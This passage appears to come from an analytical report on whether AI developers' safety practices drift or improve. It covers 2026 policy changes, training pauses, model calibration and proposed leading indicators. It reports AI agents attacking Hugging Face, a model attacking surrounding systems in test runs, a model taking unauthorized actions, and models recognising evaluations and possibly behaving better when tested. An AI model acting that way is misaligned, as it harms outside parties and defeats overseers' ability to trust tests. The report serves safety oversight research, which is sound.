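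In Anthropic's defence, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. The company also added regular reports on overall risk and a published plan for safety work. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had been pushing for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. By this account, no single move by a competitor prompted the change. The same piece says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

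If the exception was there from the start, Anthropic didn't break a promise, but its promise was weaker than most people thought. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic replied that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as depending on what others did, and called the move from an unconditional rule to a conditional one "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

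This was drift, but probably not normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers came to believe that damaged seals were safe. Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped, less careful companies would take the lead, not that training without a pause had turned out to be safe. That argument may be correct, but every company in the race can make it, which is how the loop between competitors shortens everyone's schedule.

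Later changes to the policy went in the other direction. Anthropic's log of revisions shows that on April 29 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. No accident or competing release obviously explains this. It looks like learning, or like a response to the criticism in February, and the timing test leaves out criticism. But the part about competitors has stayed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, both have an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Barkett and colleagues expect such provisions to become entrenched under normalization.

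### OpenAI applies its own threshold

OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, also have a clause about competitors. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to disclose any adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause fits the drift reading, but it does no harm unless OpenAI uses it.

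A harder test of the framework came in August 2026, when OpenAI was developing a model called Astra. After several days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the framework. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then slowed Astra's development, as the framework required.

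This decision is evidence of learning rather than drift. OpenAI applied an expensive rule while the evidence was still uncertain and put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead. Unlike the managers before Challenger's last flight, OpenAI treated missing data as a reason to wait. But the decision came only 17 days after the company had admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, when ignoring the threshold would have been very hard to defend.

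On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level, and judged the new safeguards good enough to release the model. Part of the evidence was a test, modelled on the July incident, that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra could have failed, so the result is real evidence, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour because OpenAI had concentrated its training on the behaviour that caused the incident.

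OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company whose model has just reached its highest threshold for the first time will know much more about whether the threshold was sensible, but will also have a strong motive to raise it. Anyone comparing the old and new versions should check whether a model like Astra would still count as critical, and whether that would still slow its development.

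### Corrections after the summer's incidents

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, the company could do about a sixth less of that work.

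Drift and learning both predict a correction like this, so the pause doesn't show which is happening. In Cook and Rasmussen's account, the accepted limit moves inwards after an accident and then gradually outwards again, as it did at NASA after Challenger. Whether OpenAI keeps up the monitoring will be more informative, because it takes up a sixth of the company's capacity for such work for as long as it continues. If a competitor pulls ahead in a year without incidents, OpenAI will be tempted to cut back the monitoring.

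One of the new rules directly addresses the decision of June 27. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it improved its monitoring with hindsight from the same incident, so the estimate may be too favourable. The June alert reached people who let the run continue, so the new rule on stopping probably matters more than the extra alerts.

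The rule is slight evidence of learning rather than drift, since OpenAI changed how its people decide as well as repairing the software. But managers can waive such a rule, as NASA's managers did with the launch constraint on the O-rings. OpenAI could publish how often these alerts occur and how often staff let the work continue.

Anthropic also reported two incidents in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic revealed this about two weeks after OpenAI announced its own pause, but Anthropic's pause probably began before that announcement, because several weeks of pausing had to fit between late July and the end of August. New safety information is therefore a more likely cause of the pause than competition,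 although competition may have influenced when Anthropic revealed it. On August 14, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. That is hard to reconcile with a pause already under way, unless the two statements were about different models.

Anthropic had also started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before these incidents. Taking people off products before anything goes wrong is what a learning organization should do. But better security also protects models from theft, so Anthropic had a commercial reason for the move.

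Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. A company that decides case by case when to slow down can stop slowing down without breaking any rule.

### Slowing down without an incident

A correction that comes before an accident is better evidence of learning, because the drift reading doesn't predict it. In June 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI argued at about the same time that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but neither company had to give anything up to make its statement.

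In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of AI models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was OpenAI's incident, which he thought every AI company should treat as its own. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

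Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. This is a reasonable point about any pause, since a delay adds to the safety margin only if people use it to resolve something. The argument also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, because the company was catching up with OpenAI at the time.

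By the end of November, Anthropic had acted on the proposal. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and adopted the 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. It has committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees.

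These steps are the best evidence for learning in 2026. They were expensive and followed new information about the risk, including another company's accident. But the account comes from Anthropic, and the delay was still under way in early December. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. A company that had just sold shares could afford a delay more easily than most, and Anthropic sells itself partly on its reputation for safety.

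In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because competitors might not pause, but in November it delayed a training run despite the same concern. Its written commitments had become weaker while its practice became more cautious, so a study would find drift if it looked only at policy documents and learning if it looked only at training schedules. The practice is what protects people now, but the commitments would matter more under a different chief executive or in a year when Anthropic was behind its competitors.

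### Is six weeks enough?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Anthropic's measures are a step in the right direction but far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Most of the six weeks is lost because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the training run can use better methods when it starts than it would have had in November.

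In Lifland's model, requiring a wait before new models can help with research delays progress more. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates all come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, which nobody has yet been able to check against a real slowdown.

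Lifland and Amodei are partly measuring different things. Amodei wants time to secure one model and improve its alignment before training begins, and a six-week delay provides the full six weeks for that work. Lifland asks how much later dangerous AI will arrive. A short delay can do a lot of good if the remaining safety problems are mostly practical, such as protecting a model from theft, but a few extra days will hardly matter if researchers still need a much better understanding of alignment.

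They also disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-year slowdown by American companies alone would therefore erase their lead, so even on Amodei's own figures, it looks hard to gain that much time without international coordination, the last of his three steps.

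Lifland's objection would stand even if every event of 2026 had been a clear case of learning, because a company can learn steadily and still lose safety margin. Suppose a safety team receives 40 findings a month and resolves all of them. Each year, the team learns enough to resolve 20 percent more, but faster progress brings 50 percent more findings. After one year, 60 findings arrive each month and the team resolves 48, so the backlog grows by 12 a month. After two years, 90 arrive and the team resolves about 58, so the backlog grows by about 32 a month.

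## Whether the models can be calibrated to AI releases

The example of a team that improves by 20 percent a year while its workload grows by 50 percent depends on those two percentages, and nobody outside the AI companies knows the real ones. A modeller would find them by calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches observed data, then checking the model on data it was not fitted to. This requires a record over time for each important stock, with enough detail to estimate the parameters and some data left over for the check. Conditions must also stay stable enough for last year's parameters to hold this year.

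### How modellers calibrate

Oliva (1996), in *Empirical Validation of a Dynamic Hypothesis*, calibrated a model of service work to a real operation. He asked whether the model's detailed structure matched what people knew about the operation, whether the estimated relationships supported his theory, and whether the parts together explained the overall behaviour. The first two questions matter because a model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce a curve even if its structure is wrong.

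To reduce this risk, modellers fit a model in pieces. Oliva's *Formalization of Model Partition Heuristics through Graph Theory* argues that calibrating small pieces makes it harder to force a structure to fit, and that any mismatch then shows up in the piece responsible for it. Homer's (2012) *Partial‐model testing as a validation tool for system dynamics (1983)* also treats tests of separate parts as a way to validate a model. At an AI company, a modeller could feed the actual arrivals of safety findings into the staffing part of a model and check whether it reproduced the number of findings the team resolved.

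The modeller then looks at what kind of error remains. A standard method splits the average squared error into three parts:

error = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2(1 − *r*) × (product of standard deviations)

Here *r* is the correlation between the simulated and the real series. If a simulated backlog is always ten findings too high, the error is in the first term. If it swings half as widely as the real one, the error is in the second. If its average and the size of its swings are right but the swings come in the wrong months, the error is in the third. Millennium Institute's *Calibration and Validation* gives priority to the first two terms because its model is meant to capture medium- and long-term trends, and the same priority suits a model of drift.

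Many modellers skip such checks. Gricic and Munitic (1996), in *System Dynamics Approach to Validation*, wrote that the field had made only limited use of formal quantitative tests. Zagonel and Corbet, in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, report that surveys of the field show surprisingly diverse practice. Sterman says many important tests are never done and modellers often focus too much on reproducing history. Safety models have rarely come close to the full standard. Of the six compared earlier, only the NASA exploration model had a part fitted to data, and that part covered staffing rather than safety.

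Sterman also defends including unmeasured variables. Leaving out production pressure for lack of data amounts to assuming it has no effect, which is almost certainly wrong. That is a good reason to include a guessed effect, but the model's output then depends on the guess.

### What outsiders can observe

For AI developers, the quantities in the earlier models range from public to completely hidden.

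| Quantity | Can outsiders observe it? | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public release dates | Yes | Launch announcements |
| Dates of first internal use | Rarely | Occasional disclosures |
| Length of safety testing | Partly | Press reports and testers' accounts |
| Findings opened and resolved | Hardly | Selected test results |
| Safety backlog | No | None |
| Accepted limit | Partly | Published policies and their revisions, but not each exception |
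| Capability | Partly | Several measures that disagree |
| Severe incidents | Partly | Cases that companies or victims disclose |
| Safety margin | No | None |

A modeller needs the counts in the fourth row to estimate any of the worked model's three parameters (findings per release, findings per week of development, and findings resolved per week).

### How long is the release interval?

Even the best-documented quantity depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and earlier announcements list nearly all of its models from March 2023 to November 9, 2026. The table shows the median number of days between launches, with each interval assigned to the year it ended. Models launched on the same day count as one launch.

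| Year | Every public model | Only new top models | Whole-number generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 104 | 126 | 119 |
| 2024 | 102 | 108 | 237 |
| 2025 | 65 | 75 | 444 |
| 2026 | 23 | 70 | 383 |

The first column includes small, cheap models and minor updates. The second includes only models more capable than anything Anthropic already sold to the public. It leaves out Claude Opus 5, for example, because Anthropic said that model only came close to Claude Fable 5. The last column counts only Claude 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so each figure is a single interval.

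Anthropic's release interval fell by almost four-fifths, fell by almost half, or tripled between 2023 and 2026, depending on the column. The middle column also requires a judgement about whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a new top model. The median for 2025 is 75 days if it is counted and 99 if it isn't. The illustrative team in the worked model could sustain a release every six weeks, so its backlog would grow if every public model needed a full round of checks, but not if only the top ones did.

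OpenAI's launches present a similar problem. Excluding small models, the median interval between launches was 122 days in 2024 and 65 days in 2025. But OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart in April 2025, and counting them as one release raises the 2025 median to 84 days. Google's main Gemini versions, from 1.0 in December 2023 to 3 Pro in November 2025, came at intervals of 71, 300, 104 and 238 days, which are too few and too varied to establish a trend.

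The right rule depends on how much new checking a release needs. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reports that Anthropic ran its standard evaluations on Claude Opus 4.7 and judged it not substantially different from Opus 4.6 on any key risk dimension. That release took testers' time but probably produced few new findings. A company can also create new risks without launching a model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list no new model for August 2026, but that month the company introduced a tool that lets existing models operate a web browser.

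### Internal use starts the clock earlier

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can pose unacceptable risks, and that just storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft. The Hugging Face attack, the worst incident of the year, supports this, since a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of it. A system dynamics model calibrated to public launches would have no event corresponding to the attack.

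Internal use of a model can begin long before its public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months. Counting its limited release to selected organizations in April 2026 only changes the median interval between top models from 70 days to 69. But it makes the risk start earlier, and counting from the start of internal use would make it start earlier still. This matters for any feedback delay measured from public launch, because harm from internal use may appear before then.

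Some of the data that outside modellers need already exist, and METR, an outside evaluator, has seen them. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reanalyses a METR chart of Anthropic's progress that includes unnamed internal models, and remarks that METR was allowed to share almost none of the underlying data.

### Testing time and the people who test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. According to the summary in TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight staff members and outside testers described having "just days" to test new models. Some had less than a week to test o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, and some of GPT-4's worrying abilities became apparent only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed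 and thoroughness.

The two-month delay gives a rough idea of how likely a short test is to miss such an ability. If testers discover it at a constant rate, taking two months on average, they have an 11 percent chance of finding it within a week. But one case is not enough to estimate a rate. Automated tests may also now do in a day what took people weeks in 2023, so a shorter test is evidence of drift only if testers also find less.

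Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reports that some testers were getting days instead of weeks. This report and the 2025 one don't form a time series. The 2025 baseline was months and the 2026 baseline was weeks, the testers may be different people, and testers who had enough time had less reason to talk to a reporter. The reports suggest a persistent shortage of time, but they don't show how fast it is getting worse.

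Testers also lack capacity. According to Axios, they often share a single connection to a model, with capped usage, so they can't finish large evaluations before launch. The tests also need more and more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

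The pace of releases makes the shortage worse. If one testing team covers three developers that each launch a model every 23 days, it has less than eight days per model, even when the launches are evenly spaced. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by assessing each company periodically as a whole instead of one model at a time. Regular assessments would also produce a better time series, because their dates wouldn't depend on the launch schedule.

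### Two futures from the same six months

Suppose a company did publish its safety backlog every month. A short series could still fit parameters with very different consequences.

In this illustration, two versions of the model both produce a rise in the backlog from 100 to 161 findings in six months. In the first, the team starts out falling behind by 9 findings a month, and each finding above 100 reduces the number it resolves per month by 0.05 because of the extra sorting. In the second, the team starts out falling behind by 11.5 findings a month, but for each finding above 100, managers add enough staff to resolve another 0.05 findings a month.

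| Month | Observed backlog | If the backlog slows the team | If managers add staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 118 | 122 |
| 4 | 141 | 139 | 143 |
| 6 | 161 | 161 | 161 |
| 12 | – | 243 | 206 |
| 24 | – | 501 | 263 |
| 36 | – | 963 | 294 |

For six months, both versions stay within three findings of the observed series, a difference that a few duplicate reports could explain. After that, the first backlog keeps growing and the second levels off at 330. Modellers say such parameters are not identifiable from the data.

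More data would eventually distinguish the two versions, which differ by 37 findings after a year, but the parameters might change before anyone had enough data to estimate them. Anthropic launched twelve public models in 2026 by early November, and each could change how many findings arrive or how quickly the team can resolve them.

A second series, the number of findings resolved each month, would help distinguish the two versions much sooner, because the backlog looks the same in both. If 50 findings arrive every month, the team in the first version resolves 41 a month at the start and 38 by month six. In the second version, the number resolved rises from about 38 a month to about 41.

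### Too few severe incidents

An accident model also needs an accident rate. If a company has two severe incidents in a year, and they occur independently, the data are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 a year, a thirtyfold range. Four incidents the next year could mean the rate had doubled, but even at an unchanged rate, six incidents over two years would include at least four in the second year 34 percent of the time. A year with no incidents is also weak evidence of a low rate, as the shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were.

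Minor incidents are more common, but the number recorded depends on how hard people look. A company that extends its monitoring to all training, as OpenAI did after July, should expect to record more incidents even if its models behave as before. Risk assessments can also change because a company's knowledge has changed, even if the model hasn't, so a series of them reflects changes in both danger and knowledge. Part of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, reflects what the company calls "increased uncertainty" after recent incident disclosures.

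### The boundary moves

As models become more capable, the same safety practice can leave a smaller margin. For example, an isolation method that contains one model may not contain the next. A modeller therefore needs to know how fast capability is growing. OpenAI published unusually detailed evidence on this in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training, so lower is better.

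*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it. At the new rate, the loss falls about as much in nine months as it previously did in five years. A safety model calibrated on data up to 2025 would have badly underestimated the change in 2026, even if it had fitted the earlier years perfectly.

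How far this moved the safety boundary is uncertain, because pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining, which the measure doesn't capture. He adds that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but doesn't rule it out because the sample of text is small.

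The cause of the break is also disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast rate may be temporary catch-up, and the parameter could move partway back to its old value. If instead AI is speeding up its own development, the rate could rise again. Both explanations fit the same 13 data points, but they imply very different safety margins for 2027.

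Other measures don't agree on when the acceleration happened, or whether it did:

- Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not seen, as a good calibration should. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models.
- According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.
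- nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. A growth rate estimated at one company would then have been wrong for the other for about a year.

The measurements are also becoming less reliable as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

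### Measurement changes behaviour

If a published number affects a company's freedom to release models, the company has a reason to improve that number. If regulators watched the release interval, a company could call a new model an update, or delay the public launch and keep using the model internally. If they limited pretraining loss, as Pachocki's proposal for shared standards might lead them to, a company could put more effort into later training. That could hide a lot of progress, as OpenAI's own record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 shows.

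Benchmarks may already have this problem. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent, the companies may be training on the test. Evaluators also depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said "you have to stay on their good side", and an evaluator who might lose access has a reason to soften a bad result.

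AI models may also behave differently when tested. METR's *Notes* (2026) summarize a study of 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves, and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake. If models behave better when they recognize a test, safety results can improve from one release to the next while behaviour outside tests stays the same.

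Publication is still useful because, although a company can manipulate one number fairly easily, several that have to agree are harder to manipulate. For instance, if a company moved models into internal use to lengthen the public release interval, the dates of internal use would reveal it.

### Predicting, ranking and detecting

Current data are not enough to predict when an accident will happen. A prediction would require the safety margin, the rate at which it shrinks and the size of the shocks it has to absorb, none of which is known for any AI developer. Capability is one of the better-measured quantities, but even its measurement error would leave a wide range of dates. METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time people take to do them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible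 errors in the human times could shift a model's task length by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If task length doubled every four months, that error alone would move the date at which models reach a given task length by almost five months either way.

A model can rank policies with weaker data, but the ranking has to hold for every set of parameters that fits the data. In the two-version example, suppose that in month six managers can either clear 60 old findings once or permanently add enough staff to resolve 6 or 10 more findings a month.

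| Policy from month 6 | Backlog in month 18 if the backlog slows the team | Backlog in month 18 if managers add staff |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 60 findings once | 245 | 206 |
| Resolve 6 more a month | 258 | 183 |
| Resolve 10 more a month | 194 | 147 |

Adding capacity for 10 findings is best in both versions. But the choice between the other two policies depends on which version is true, and a modeller can't tell which from the first six months of backlog data. So a modeller can already recommend that an AI company adopt a policy that performs best under every plausible set of parameters, if its cost is acceptable. Choosing between closely matched policies requires better data. Sterman adds that results usually depend more on what a model includes than on its parameters, so the ranking should also hold when the model's structure changes.

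The most realistic use of these models is to detect a change of direction. This requires a series measured the same way each time, but its absolute values can be wrong. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time of task length changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the task lengths themselves were much less certain. Stronger people may have done the harder tasks, and this untested bias could also change the doubling time.

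Outsiders can already detect changes in release intervals and capability, though changes in capability are more disputed. They can't yet detect changes in the safety backlog or the safety margin, which would be more informative about drift. They may also learn of a change late. For example, the break in OpenAI's loss dates from February 2026, but OpenAI didn't publish the series until November 22, about nine months later.

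### The series worth publishing

A few records would make the most difference:

- For each model, the dates of first internal use, the start and end of safety testing, and public release. These would settle most arguments about the release interval and replace testers' recollections with a measured testing period.
- The number of safety findings opened and resolved each month, by severity, and the number still open at each release. A modeller could then estimate all three parameters of the worked model.
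- Every exception to a safety rule, with the reason for it. This would show the limit people actually work to, which a published policy can't.
- Alerts and incidents per hour of monitored activity, so that better monitoring doesn't look like worse behaviour.
- Pretraining loss on a fixed sample of text. Mowshowitz asks Anthropic, Google and others to follow OpenAI, and thinks the trend within each company is useful even if the numbers can't be compared between companies.

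Companies will object that publishing some of this information helps competitors, and Pachocki acknowledges that drawback for the loss figures. The objection is weaker for counts of open and resolved findings, which reveal little about how a model works. Where the objection is justified, a company could give the full record to an outside evaluator, who would publish only the trend.

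## Early-warning indicators

An AI company that kept full records of its findings, exceptions and alerts would still have to reduce them to a few numbers that somebody checks regularly. Some would be lagging indicators, which count harm already done. To catch drift, the company also needs leading indicators, which change before harm occurs. People in the oil refining industry have argued for about two decades over which numbers are leading indicators.

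### What refineries count

In March 2005 an explosion hit BP's refinery in Texas City. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) reports that the site's injury rate had been a third of the industry average, and that in 2004 BP paid the whole workforce a bonus because the rate had improved. Three people died at the site that year, but the injury rate excluded deaths. Leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, but nobody's bonus depended on them. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, so they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

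In 2007 the US Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the steelworkers' union to write a standard for better indicators, according to *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (Keim, 2012). The unions on the drafting committee withdrew in 2009. The resulting standard, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, sorts indicators into four tiers. The AI examples in this table are only suggestions.

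| Tier | At a refinery | Possible equivalent at an AI company | Meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger escapes of material | A model does serious harm outside the company | The public |
| 2 | Smaller escapes of material | A model does minor harm outside the company | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | An agent gets past one safeguard and another stops it | The site |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Fixes are overdue | The site |

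As Keim explained to the board, the standard defines tiers 1 and 2 precisely, while each company defines its own tiers 3 and 4. This is reasonable because plants differ, but it means outsiders can't see or compare the numbers most likely to reveal drift early.

Hopkins thinks the labels "leading" and "lagging" matter much less than people suppose. One official British guide treats an alarm that fails during a test as a leading indicator in some passages and a lagging one in others. He prefers to ask whether an event happens often enough to give a meaningful rate. The Texas City refinery had more than one leak a day in 2004, so its leak rate was a good indicator under either label. When failures in real use are too rare to give a meaningful rate, he advises tracking the closest earlier step in the chain of causes that happens often enough. Severe AI incidents are too rare, so a company has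 to go back at least as far as failed safeguards and unresolved findings.

He also warns that managers can easily distort measures of safety activity without lying. For example, a manager who must train more people can shorten the course. Making a failure rate look better usually takes some dishonesty, so failure rates are a safer measure.

### Indicators built on assumptions

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, doubts that any general list of indicators will help much. Just before the loss of Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month, and none of them helped predict it. She proposes starting from the assumptions on which a particular system's safety depends. For each assumption, the organization records how and when to check it and what to do if it fails.

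NASA's technical authority could protect the shuttle only if engineers brought their decisions to it. If approvals took too long, engineers might start to bypass it. A rising approval time would therefore be an early warning, and the planned response would be to find the cause and shorten it.

Researchers tried a method based on Leveson's at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, six of which the staff already used. The plant adopted 14. The trial is evidence that the method finds signs worth monitoring, but not that those signs predict accidents.

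Someone also has to protect the indicator from changes that weaken it. When the Bhopal plant switched off the refrigeration for its methyl isocyanate, it raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning.

### Seven indicators for an AI developer

The feedback loops in the earlier models suggest seven indicators. Each rests on an assumption of the kind Leveson describes, for example that testers find serious problems before release.

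| Indicator | Formula | Loop it watches | Worrying direction | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog growth per release | (Findings opened − findings resolved) ÷ releases | A long backlog leaves less time for fixing | Up | Close findings without fixing them |
| Age of open findings | Median days since someone recorded them | Teams postpone fixes at every release | Up | Close old findings and reopen them as new |
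| Exception rate | Releases needing an exception ÷ all releases | Each exception makes the next one easier | Up | Loosen the rule |
| Testing per capability gain | Tester-days ÷ points gained on a fixed capability scale | Competition shortens testing | Down | Choose a scale that barely moves |
| Late discovery | Serious problems found after release ÷ all serious problems found | Firefighting crowds out prevention | Up | Downgrade problems, or stop looking after release |
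| Accepted repeats | Repeat anomalies closed as acceptable ÷ all repeat anomalies closed | Harmless outcomes lower the perceived risk | Up | Record each repeat as a new problem |
| Alert-to-decision time | Median hours from an alert to a recorded decision | Overload slows people down | Up | Always decide quickly to continue |

Several of these indicators can also worsen while a company is learning. For example, the backlog may grow when tests improve. But better tests should also catch problems earlier, so late discovery should fall. If the backlog and late discovery both rise, drift is the more likely explanation.

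Testing per capability gain is the hardest indicator to interpret, because automation can shorten tests without weakening them. The company could check by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the tests catch. If the tests catch as many as before, the drop in tester-days is probably harmless.

A fast decision can still be a bad one, as when OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the June alert. The log should record what people decided and why, as well as how long they took. The exception log should also include every change to the rules, since people need fewer exceptions when a rule is loosened.

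### Two quarters without an accident

Suppose a company starts the year with 40 open findings and then reports these figures, all of them invented.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | 0 | 0 |
| Releases | 3 | 5 |
| Findings opened | 66 | 100 |
| Findings resolved | 60 | 75 |
| Backlog growth per release | 2 | 5 |
| Median age of open findings | 30 days | 41 days |
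| Releases needing an exception | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Tester-days per point of capability | 240 ÷ 6 = 40 | 250 ÷ 10 = 25 |
| Serious problems found after release | 2 of 20 (10%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Repeat anomalies closed as acceptable | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Median time from alert to decision | 2 hours | 5 hours |

A manager could honestly report a good second quarter. There were no severe incidents, the team resolved 25 percent more findings, and testing before launch found about four serious problems per release, down from six.

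The absence of severe incidents is weak evidence of safety. If the expected number had doubled, from 0.2 in the first quarter to 0.4 in the second, the company would still have a 55 percent chance of having no severe incidents in either quarter. The drop from six problems to four is much less reassuring given the rise in problems found after release, which suggests that testers missed more.

Any one of these changes could still be due to chance. If the true share of late discoveries had not changed, a rise at least this large would happen about 18 percent of the time. The second-quarter share is probably too low, though, because problems in the newest releases have had less time to surface. All seven indicators worsened, but they aren't independent evidence. Tester-days hardly changed while releases went from three to five, so each release got 50 tester-days instead of 80. That drop alone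 could have caused most of the other changes, so the manager can start by looking at testing time per release.

### How often an alarm is right

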